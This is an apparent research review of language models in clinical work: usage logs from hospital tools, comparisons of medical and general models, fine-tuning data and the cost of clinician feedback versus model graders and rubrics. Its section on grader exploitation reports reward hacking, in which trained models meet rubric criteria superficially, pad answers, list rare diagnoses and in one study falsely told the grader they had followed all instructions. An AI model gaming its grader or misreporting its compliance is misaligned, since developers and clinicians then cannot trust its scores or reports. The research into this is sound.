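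Stanford's log has a similar pattern. In ChatEHR's first three months, 30.3% of queries were requests for a summary and 27.6% were requests for a review of the record, for example to check whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *User Tools*.

These shares are approximate because language models sorted the prompts in both studies. At Stanford, two clinicians agreed with the automatic label for 73.5% of a sample on average. Duke had a physician check the categories but didn't measure accuracy, and the most active fifth of its users ran 59% of the tasks. Requests also varied by job. Half of attending physicians' tasks were requests for summaries, while 43% of registered nurses' tasks were requests for a judgement or calculation, though the nurses with access were mostly early volunteers.

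A tool's design also affects what people ask it. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so few users would ask it to. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website with the opposite bias. Clinicians type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site asks them not to enter patients' confidential information, which rules out requests about a real record. About a third of the questions were about medical knowledge, e.g. whether stenting inside the skull is routine for strokes. Another third were about treatment, and a fifth described a case and asked about diagnosis or the next step. The rest included requests for patient explanations and note templates. Around 20% of the conversations went beyond one question and answer.

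Staff at an academic medical centre used a more general chat service in yet another way. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* analysed 25,173 interactions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 there from December 2023 to May 2024. The most common task was writing professional communications (23.9%), compared with 12.5% for improving medical knowledge.

Exam questions are therefore reasonable, if narrow, preparation for a chatbot that answers general medical questions, but they are a poor match for a tool built into the patient record, where most of the work is finding and summarizing information.

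### The comparisons of 2024

Jeong and colleagues compared each of the ten medical models with the general model it was built from, using 22 sets of text questions, eight of them about clinical notes. Earlier evaluations had often used one prompt for every model, which can favour the model the prompt was written for. Jeong and colleagues instead chose the best prompt for each model from up to 110 combinations of wording and worked examples. They counted a win for the medical model only if its lead was statistically significant, which they tested by randomly resampling the test questions 10,000 times.

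With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons on medical-knowledge questions, tied 56.2% and lost 34.8%. On clinical notes, they won 28.0%, tied 36.0% and lost 36.0%. With three worked examples, they won 26.7% of the clinical-note comparisons and lost 56.7%.

These averages hide a large difference between kinds of training. Turning the published percentages for clinical notes back into counts, and grouping the models by what they learned from, gives the following results without worked examples:

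| Training material | Models | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions or chats, starting from Llama 2 | Med42-v1, Clinical Camel | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Exam questions and other instructions, starting from Llama 3 Instruct | Med42-v2 (two sizes) | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Research articles and guidelines | Meditron (two sizes), BioMistral, BioMedGPT-LM | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| Undisclosed | OpenBioLLM (two sizes) | 2 | 9 | 5 |

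Two of the ten models, Clinical Camel and Med42-v1, account for 13 of the 21 wins. Both were built on a version of Llama 2 that had not been tuned to follow instructions, so almost any training in answering questions would probably have helped them, as Jeong and colleagues also suggest. When the prompt included worked examples, Clinical Camel won none of its three comparisons and lost two, which supports this explanation. Med42-v1 still won two of three, so it may have gained something more from its training.

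The Med42-v2 models are a better guide to current practice because they started from models that already followed instructions. Training on thousands of exam questions made little difference to their performance on notes. The models trained on articles did much worse, which is evidence against continued pre-training on research papers but only weak evidence about instruction tuning.

Jeong and colleagues also tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then did slightly better on medical knowledge, by an average of 1.6%, but had no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

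None of these tests resembles a request to summarise a record. The clinical-note questions asked, for instance, what an abbreviation meant or whether a patient had diabetes, and the full notes were no longer than 3,000 tokens. The group's earlier paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that it covers only questions with fixed answers and notes that Google's Med-PaLM 2 had produced physician-level answers to open-ended questions from the public.

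Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, used tests that the medical models were unlikely to have trained on. These included 347 case quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine and 140 from JAMA. The results on the New England Journal cases were:

| Medical model | Correct | General model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
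| OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.1% | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 30.0% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.3% |
| Med42-70B | 56.5% | Llama-2-70B-chat | 43.5% |
| Clinical Camel-70B | 38.9% | Llama-2-70B-chat | 43.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | 37.2% | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 46.4% |

The medical models generally did worse on tasks that depend less on medical knowledge. One test used 20 long, fictional patient records to check whether a model could recognise when the information it needed was missing. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9%, compared with 91.7% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. That is a serious weakness for clinical work, because a clinician who asks about a colonoscopy that never took place needs to be told that there isn't one. Med42 was again an exception on some tasks, such as listing a patient's current problems from a note, where it did better than Llama 2.

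Dorfner and colleagues' comparison helps someone choose between finished models, but it does not isolate the effect of medical training. Jeong and colleagues list OpenBioLLM-8B as starting from plain Llama-3-8B, without the instruction tuning that Meta gave the version in the table. BioMistral started from an older release of Mistral than the one it lost to. Part of each gap may therefore come from better general tuning of the general-purpose models.

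Some low scores also reflect a failure to answer in a usable form. PMC-LLaMA, tuned on biomedical papers, got 2.3% of the New England Journal cases right, far below chance. It and two other small medical models produced incomprehensible text until the researchers rearranged the prompt.

### Tests closer to clinical work

High exam scores can be misleading. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but leading models' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

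Only 5% of evaluations of language models in healthcare used real patient records, according to a review led by Bedi and cited in Bedi and colleagues' paper on MedHELM. About 64% focused on licensing exams and diagnosis. These figures describe testing rather than training, but the two are connected, because a developer who tunes a model on exam questions and then reports an exam score may never notice that the model can't summarise a chart.

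Bedi and colleagues built MedHELM to fill this gap. With help from 29 clinicians, they listed 121 medical tasks in five categories and assembled tests for every category. Twelve of the 13 tests they created from scratch use health records. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Lowest to highest of nine models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
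| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did badly at calculating medical values from notes, writing database queries and assigning billing codes. For comparison, the best models answer about 99% of MedQA questions correctly. Scores are not strictly comparable across categories, because language models graded most of the free text while programs checked the codes and queries. A lenient grader would raise the writing scores. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are well below what current models can achieve.

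MedArena ranks models by which answers clinicians prefer. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 comparisons between 12 models, an average of about 260 per model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last. On MedHELM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 63% of its comparisons and GPT-4o won 57%. One likely reason for the difference is that clinicians value things that most tests don't measure. Of the 153 choices that came with an explanation, about a third mentioned depth and detail and only a fifth mentioned accuracy. The answers clinicians preferred were typically 15% longer, though length had no significant effect once Wu and colleagues controlled for other differences between the models.

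Neither MedHELM nor MedArena includes a medically tuned model, which is their main limitation for the question of medical tuning. Wu and colleagues wanted to include OpenEvidence and a similar product, but neither had an interface that MedArena could connect to. OpenEvidence did beat three general models in the comparison by 149 physicians described earlier. Another 2026 study, with 12 clinicians as graders, reached the opposite conclusion, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a post on the blog of a vendor, iatroX. OpenEvidence also searches the medical literature before it answers, so a win could come from its sources rather than its tuning.

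The best evidence on real requests about real records comes from hospitals' own tools. Shah, Ambers and colleagues split 719 summaries from one such tool, ChatEHR, into separate claims and compared each claim with the record. The average summary contained 0.73 claims that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it, though half of the summaries had at most one such claim. A manual review of summaries from the pilot found that models typically confused the order of events, mixed up test values or attributed an action to the wrong person. Exam questions give a model little practice at avoiding these mistakes, because the exam writer has already put the events in order.

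Performance also varied a lot by task. In two early trials at Stanford, clinicians could use about two thirds of the summaries written for appointments at an ear, nose and throat clinic, but only one in eight of the summaries written for nurses at the end of a shift. The developers responded by improving the prompts and the selection of data.

Duke had a similar experience with Scout, which runs on OpenAI's general GPT models and links each claim to its source in the record. In a randomised trial, it cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%, with accuracy no worse than theirs by the trial's standard. Clinicians testing a discharge-summary prompt later found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only people familiar with how doctors write prescriptions could spot the error. Duke fixed it by adding one sentence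 to the prompt, telling the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. The fix required clinicians' knowledge, but not thousands of training examples.

### Are the datasets to blame?

Several explanations fit the 2024 comparisons equally well. Exam questions and research articles may be the wrong material for teaching clinical work. General models were probably trained on many of the same papers and questions already, in which case repeating them would add little even if they were relevant. Narrow training can also make a model forget other abilities, such as following instructions. And a small research group may be less skilled at tuning than Meta or Google.

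A fair test would tune copies of one general model on equal amounts of different data and change nothing else. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, come closest. They started with two small models that had not been instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one copy of each on didactic data, meaning medical facts not tied to a particular patient, such as textbook passages and exam questions about definitions. They trained another on clinical data, which combined exam questions about patients with tasks built from the hospital records in MIMIC-III. These tasks gave the model only what was in the record at a given stage of the patient's stay. They trained other copies on mixtures, and used the same number of training tokens for every copy.

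The table compares these copies with the instruction-tuned versions that the models' developers released. The first three rows are percentages. The drugs row uses F1, a combined measure of recall and precision, and the last row is a quality score from a language model.

| Task on MIMIC-III records | Qwen: developer's version | Qwen: didactic data | Qwen: clinical data | Llama: developer's version | Llama: didactic data | Llama: clinical data |
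|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the hospital service | 50 | 59 | 73 | 61 | 77 | 81 |
| Identify the main diagnosis | 75 | 76 | 83 | 62 | 55 | 72 |
| Predict where the patient goes next | 43 | 26 | 52 | 44 | 31 | 57 |
| List drugs at discharge | 16.0 | 16.2 | 30.2 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Write discharge instructions | 2.51 | 2.08 | 2.53 | 2.58 | 1.87 | 2.45 |

With the same base model and amount of training, the clinical data produced better results on every task, which is good evidence that the type of data matters. On MedQA, the two kinds of data produced almost equal scores for Qwen (56.3% and 56.4%) and scores about a point apart for Llama, so the difference would have been hard to see from an exam score alone.

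Fan and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about clinicians' feedback. They built the test from the same hospital database as the clinical training data, using the same method, so the models tuned on that data had trained on examples very similar to the test. None of the clinical examples was an answer a clinician wrote to a colleague's request, and clinicians rarely need a model to predict which service will admit a patient. On the one task that involved writing, tuning on the clinical data did no better than the developers' ordinary instruction tuning. The accuracy scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 cases per task. With so few, a score near 50% could be off by ten points either way.

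Mixing in one quarter clinical data gave Qwen most of the benefit on the first three tasks, but only half of it on listing drugs. Llama's results were less regular, and the same mixture did worse than purely didactic data at predicting the hospital service. These results give some support for combining cheap public questions with a smaller amount of record-based data, but they don't establish a reliable way to do it.

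Two other studies vary the data, but neither quite answers the question. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) compares a model tuned on medical questions and answers with the same model tuned on treatment decisions. Both sets came from a database of diseases and drugs, so clinicians wrote neither. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) reports on two models for African settings. Clinicians had curated about 32% of the maternal health model's data, and its overall score rose from 4.07 to 4.27 after tuning. The vaccination model had no clinician-curated data. A language model produced most of its examples from web pages, and its score fell from 4.25 to 4.03. These results fit the idea that clinicians' involvement helps, but the two models also covered different subjects. When asked for an overall preference, clinicians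 rated the vaccination model and its untuned original almost equally.

Text that clinicians have written or corrected can also cause problems. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 visits for which a clinician had edited an AI product's draft note. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained something the model could not have known, perhaps from an unrecorded conversation. A model trained on such notes learns to add plausible details without evidence.

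The researchers tested this on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, using simulated edits based on the summaries doctors had written. Three small models tuned on all the edits produced summaries that were closer to the doctors' versions but included more unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style before tuning, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the record. The same risk applies to any repurposed dataset that pairs a patient's earlier notes with the doctor's final summary.

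No published study appears to have compared two copies of the same model, one tuned on repurposed data and the other on an equal amount of clinician-written answers to clinicians' own requests. It is therefore plausible but unproven that repurposed data caused the poor results. The experiment would be affordable, since the main cost would be about $234,000 for 1,000 clinician-written answers at $234 each. Other clinicians could then judge the two models' answers blind on new requests from the same hospital.

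### Where medical tuning has helped

Tuning works best when the training examples closely match the task, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. Tuning on Fan and colleagues' clinical data raised Qwen's score for listing a patient's drugs at discharge from 19.4 to 30.2. Tuning on hospital records also made the Yale model described earlier better at suggesting diagnoses. In both cases, the correct answers came from the patients' records.

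*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses the same idea, checking predictions against what happened later in the patient's record. A language model, rather than clinicians, compared 50 pairs of predictions and judged the tuned model's response better than the untuned one's 84% of the time. The tuned model tied its reasoning more closely to the patient's changing condition. It also wrote in more detail, which may itself have influenced the judgements.

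Small models seem to have the most to gain. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), small Qwen3 models trained on psychiatric cases outperformed the originals in 10 of 12 comparisons on non-psychiatric medical tests, including every comparison for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the original on 11 of 12 measures of tasks such as turning a conversation into a note, and matched it on the other. Those measures include similarity to a reference text, so they can't show whether a note is safe to use. But the results show that narrow medical training need not damage a model's other medical abilities.

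Another good reason to tune a model is to teach it a style. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes four trials of further adapting MedGemma, Google's open medical models. The developers considered imitation of human examples essential only for writing chest X-ray reports, because the model had to learn radiologists' unwritten conventions. For questions about long health records, they used reinforcement learning instead.

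Developers can also reduce the risk of forgetting. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* mixed an equal quantity of general instructions and reasoning examples into clinical training to protect abilities such as following instructions and handling numbers.

These successes matter most to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers. It may have thousands of past discharge letters or coded diagnoses that match the task exactly, and it may not be allowed to send the records to a larger model elsewhere. A hospital that can use a leading general model under a suitable contract has less reason to tune its own, because a better prompt may fix the same errors in an afternoon.

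## Can less feedback, or cheaper feedback, replace clinicians' work?

A developer can spend less on clinicians' feedback by buying fewer examples, or by having a language model write the examples, judge the responses or apply clinicians' criteria. Each approach has worked on some clinical tasks, and a model can write a rubric for about a thousandth of what it costs to have a clinician write one. But a model in training also learns from the mistakes in cheaper feedback, and sometimes learns to exploit them.

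### Fewer examples, chosen carefully

The case for small datasets goes back to LIMA, a language model released in 2023. Meta and several universities made it by tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no rankings. People judged its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. LIMA's developers argued that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that tuning mostly teaches it how to present an answer.

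Google's Med-PaLM, from about the same time, applied a similar idea to medicine. Clinicians wrote a few dozen example answers to health questions. Google used these examples to learn a short sequence of numbers that goes in front of every prompt, and left the model unchanged. Clinicians judged about 62% of the original model's answers consistent with scientific consensus, compared with about 93% of Med-PaLM's. The questions came from the public, though, and the original model had probably learned most of the facts already.

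Results vary more on narrower clinical tasks. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on fewer than 5,000 examples per task. With 300 examples, Llama 3's F1 score for spotting urinary tract infections in short case descriptions rose from 0.63 to 0.98. GPT-4 drafted the cases and three physicians corrected them. But 1,300 demonstrations barely improved Llama 3's ability to decide whether a doctor or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message.

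An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a task in which training on 700 demonstrations did not improve the models. The task was to choose between three causes of low blood sodium from laboratory values. Llama 3 scored 0.18 both before and after training, roughly what a model would score by naming the same cause every time.

The difficulty of the task therefore matters more than the number of examples. None of these projects tuned one model on increasing numbers of clinicians' answers, so they don't show how many answers a buyer needs. A hospital could find out by tuning on 250 answers, then 500, then 1,000, and paying for more only while the results keep improving.

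### Instructions written by a model

Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford, made machine-written examples popular. Its developers gave an OpenAI model 175 human-written tasks to imitate and got back 52,000 instructions with responses. Generating these and tuning a small model on them cost about $600. Later that year, Berkeley researchers found that crowdworkers gave high ratings to models tuned on ChatGPT's output, which had picked up its confident style but gained little factual knowledge. A clinician may find a wrong dose harder to spot when the rest of the answer reads well.

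Patient records offer a way around this problem because they supply the facts, and the model only has to find and combine them. For *TIMER*, Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025) gave de-identified records from an academic medical centre to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers and listed the dates of the entries that supported each answer. At $234 each, 5,000 clinician-written answers would cost $1.17 million.

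The researchers tuned two small models on this material and tested them on MedAlign, whose requests and answers clinicians had written.

| Model | Correct answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on short medical questions | 45.9% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on *TIMER*'s examples | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on *TIMER*'s examples | 60.4% | 43.2% |

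Llama's gain of about 7 points is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty in each score, which is between 5 and 6 points. Qwen's gain could easily be due to chance. A small OpenAI model did the grading, though its scores had closely matched clinicians' scores in a separate check. The second row supports the earlier finding that ordinary medical questions are poor preparation for requests about records.

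Machine-written instructions also have gaps in coverage. Gemini tended to write questions about the beginning and end of a record and neglect the middle. Clinicians favored recent events, and 55% of MedAlign's instructions concern the last quarter of the patient's history. Cui and colleagues could correct Gemini's bias by requesting questions about every period. A model trained on evenly spread questions then did best on an evenly spread test, but one trained on questions about recent events did best on MedAlign. A developer who uses machine-written instructions therefore still has to know what clinicians will ask.

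### What preference pairs add to demonstrations

Savage and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show a model a bad response beside each good one. After training on demonstrations, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a better response a and a worse response b, DPO reduces

−log σ( β [ log( p(a) / p₀(a) ) − log( p(b) / p₀(b) ) ] ).

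Here p is the probability that the model now gives a response, p₀ is the probability before DPO began, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. This is the loss used for InstructGPT's reward model, except that the change in each response's probability replaces its score. Training makes response a more likely relative to response b.

| Task | Measure | Llama 3: original, demonstrations, added pairs | Mistral: original, demonstrations, added pairs |
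|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a urinary tract infection | F1 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer open-ended exam questions | Correct | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note | Score out of 5 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choose who answers a message | F1 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Judge a message's urgency | F1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

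The article gives two figures for how well Mistral, after training on demonstrations, chose who should answer. By either figure, pairs of contrasting examples clearly helped with that task. They also helped both models with exam questions and summaries. They helped only Llama with judging urgency, and they added nothing to the infection task, which follows a strict written rule. Savage and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach simple associations between words, while contrasting examples teach subtler distinctions.

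These gains needed no extra work from clinicians. The bad responses were the label the physician hadn't chosen, a random wrong exam option, or a summary by an older model. When the only choices are doctor and assistant, the wrong answer follows from the right one, so the pair contains no new medical information. The improvement must have come from the way the model trained on the labels. This training took two to four times as much computing, but 1,000 steps still took less than three hours on one chip.

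A buyer should therefore pay clinicians for correct answers first and produce the wrong ones cheaply. Paying for rankings as well makes little sense for a task with a fixed set of answers. Rankings are more useful for summaries or advice, where two responses can both be acceptable and only a clinician can tell which is better. The study doesn't show how much such rankings would add, because GPT-4 wrote the good summaries and judged the results.

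### Model judgements in place of clinicians'

Letting a model compare or score responses saves the most time when a clinician would have to read a lot. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), seven physicians scored summaries of patients' earlier visits on nine qualities. A physician took about ten minutes per summary, which cost $28 at $170 an hour. OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.82, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.87 among physicians when the scoring form was first tested.

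Agreement in other studies ranges from near-perfect to very low. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The rate depends heavily on how researchers count agreement. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Automated graders do best when the criteria are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted an AI system's answers to surgical patients into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93% of them. By contrast, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Combining the graders' votes helped little.

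Graders also don't always err in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four models judged whether 50 responses were suitably uncertain. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for instance, passed 16 responses that this clinician failed and failed only one that the clinician passed. The graders in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) were stricter than clinicians on average. Their scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, and agreement was lowest on clinical safety. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader will err toward strictness and has to check its errors for each task.

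A small amount of clinicians' work can make a grader much better. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 28% and 30% of scores for one set of difficult cases, while physicians agreed with each other on 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% on the same cases but fell short on others. The researchers raised the agreement of a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, from 46% to 61% by tuning it on 93 physician-scored responses to two cases. Even at ten minutes a score, those scores would cost about $2,600.

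Across five tasks, tuning the grader on 2 to 46 cases improved agreement by 4 to 15 points. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes made the grader worse. The tuned model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so a hospital can use it without sending records elsewhere. However, it learns the scoring habits of the physicians who scored its examples, including any leniency.

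### Medical models trained on rubrics

In these studies the model under test could not adapt to the grader. Reinforcement learning gives it that chance.

Developers have nevertheless trained several medical models this way. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes an open Chinese model trained in several stages of reinforcement learning against an automatic scoring system instead of fixed answer keys. For each new case, *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) retrieves similar cases with their rubrics and has a model write a new rubric that rewards good advice and penalises dangerous advice. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B graded its own responses to the easier HealthBench conversations. After training on those grades, it beat OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones.

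Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reused clinicians' existing criteria even more widely. They took thousands of criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench conversations about health data, then grouped and reduced them to 29 reusable ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. For each prompt, a model selects the criteria that apply. Models trained this way scored nearly as well as those trained on rubrics that physicians had written separately for each conversation. Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 0.345 to 0.051 when the researchers skipped the selection and applied all 29 criteria to every conversation.

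Having a model write every rubric is cheaper still. Shah, Hines and colleagues, who work for or with the company whose software they tested, paid 2 cents for each model-written rubric, against $29.50 for a clinician's at $100 an hour. For early versions of the software, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's on how to rank notes less often than two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. For later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as often, partly because the notes had improved and the clinicians agreed less about which was best.

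*Rubricon*, by researchers at the data vendor Handshake AI, found a much weaker match on HealthBench, where its rankings of eight models' responses had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the rankings from physicians' rubrics. Training a small Qwen model on Rubricon's rubrics still raised its score on physicians' criteria by 20.5%, so a rough reward can be useful. But the rubric writer had seen a physician's response to every prompt, so the method still relied on clinicians' work. The researchers recommend that experts always review such rubrics. Their company sells experts' time and so has an interest in this advice, but the low correlation supports it.

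### Whether models exploit the grader

One reason clinicians are still needed is to find the mistakes of a model used as a grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and asked three stronger models to check them. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically, the response included only one of the two things a criterion asked for, or touched on the right topic without making the required point.

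With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. This grader costs substantially more to run, which may use up part of what a developer saves on clinicians.

The other way is to satisfy the rubric and neglect everything it leaves out. Even with the better grader, models judging by the rubric chose the trained model's responses on 86% of prompts, while models of the same quality judging without a rubric chose the original model's on 78%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would fix this.

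*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes worse answers to the way rubrics add up points. After training on additive rubrics, a small Qwen model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Shortening the responses by 42% did not restore the score, so length alone was not the cause.

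The researchers' remedy is to put criteria into groups and give credit for a group only when the response meets all of them. The earlier rubric for an annual physical shows the effect. Under simple addition, the summary of the wrong visit scored 0.31. Now group "right visit", "blood pressure and dose" and "no invented findings", with a combined weight of 2.9, and put the other two lines in a second group with a weight of 1.0. The wrong-visit summary fails both groups and scores 0. The page-long summary fails only the second and scores

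2.9 / 3.9 ≈ 0.74,

down from 0.92. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Training with these changes raised the score on physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model did all the scoring, so clinicians might judge the damage differently.

Some exploits are easier to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models learned to add rare diseases to every list of diagnoses, or to give diagnoses vague enough to match almost anything. The researchers added a penalty for both. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), which is not about medicine, a model's responses included misleading statements to the grader that the model had followed all the instructions. Adding two criteria stopped this. In both cases, somebody had to read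 the responses to notice the problem.

A model can easily list what a good answer might mention, so clinicians should spend their hours identifying what an answer must not do and which omissions would make the rest of it worthless.

### When rubrics become cheaper than judging every response

Suppose a developer has 1,000 clinical requests and wants scores for N responses to them. In the first plan, a clinician spends ten minutes on each response, as the physicians who scored summaries did. At $170 an hour, scoring all N responses costs $28.33N.

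In the second plan, clinicians write one rubric per request at 17.7 minutes each, the average for an accepted rubric in the study of visit notes. They also audit 500 of the grader's scores, at ten minutes each, and the grader charges 5 cents a response:

| Item | Clinicians' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rubrics | 295 hours | $50,150 |
| Audit of 500 scores | 83 hours | $14,167 |
| Model grader | None | $0.05N |

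The two plans cost the same when

28.33N = 64,317 + 0.05N, so N ≈ 2,270.

Rubrics are therefore cheaper once each request has more than about 2.3 responses. Clinicians' pay hardly affects this threshold, because it raises or lowers the cost of both methods together. The time per judgement matters more. If each judgement or audit takes a clinician only two minutes, the break-even point rises to about 9,400 responses, or more than nine per request.

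A reinforcement-learning run far exceeds either figure. The run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt for 300 steps, a total of 153,600 responses. At ten minutes each, clinicians would need 25,600 hours to judge them all, at a cost of $4.4 million. The rubrics, audit and grader would cost about $72,000.

Nobody would pay clinicians to judge every response in such a run. The practical alternative to the rubrics is a reward model trained on a sample of clinicians' preferences, as with InstructGPT. The 10,000 rankings in the earlier example would cost about $113,000 before any vendor's fee. That is closer to the cost of the rubrics, so the choice should depend on which method produces the better model.

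The calculation also assumes a single audit. Exploitation can grow during training, so a careful developer would audit new responses several times. Five audits would raise the break-even point to about 4,300 responses. If a better grader cost 50 cents a response, grading the whole run would cost $76,800, more than the clinicians' work in the second plan.

### Where the substitutes fail

If the same model, or a closely related one, writes the examples and grades the results, the grading won't reveal errors common to both steps. GPT-4 did both in the summary task, so a summary could score well by resembling GPT-4's own. Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 10% of dangerous responses independently, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. But if all three have learned the same outdated guideline, they will all miss every dangerous response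 that follows it. The leniency of the four graders described above suggests that shared errors are a real risk.

Rare cases are a problem because audits are small. If a grader mishandles a condition that appears in one response in 1,000, a random audit of 500 has a

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

chance of including even one example. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 audited responses. It is cheaper to have clinicians list the rare conditions that would do most harm and audit those separately. They could also write the examples for them, since a model asked for typical cases will mostly produce common ones.

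Clinicians' feedback on local practice is the hardest to replace, because much of that practice isn't written down anywhere a model could have been trained on it. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* notes that health systems differ in how they treat patients and write notes, and argues that models will have to learn each system's preferences. Direct evidence for this is thin. The best example is the message-sorting task, because a general model's training wouldn't cover which questions one clinic leaves to its medical assistants. A single physician graded 2,400 messages for that task. At a minute each, that would take 40 hours and cost $6,800, which a hospital can afford, but the model then learns only one physician's view of how the clinic works.
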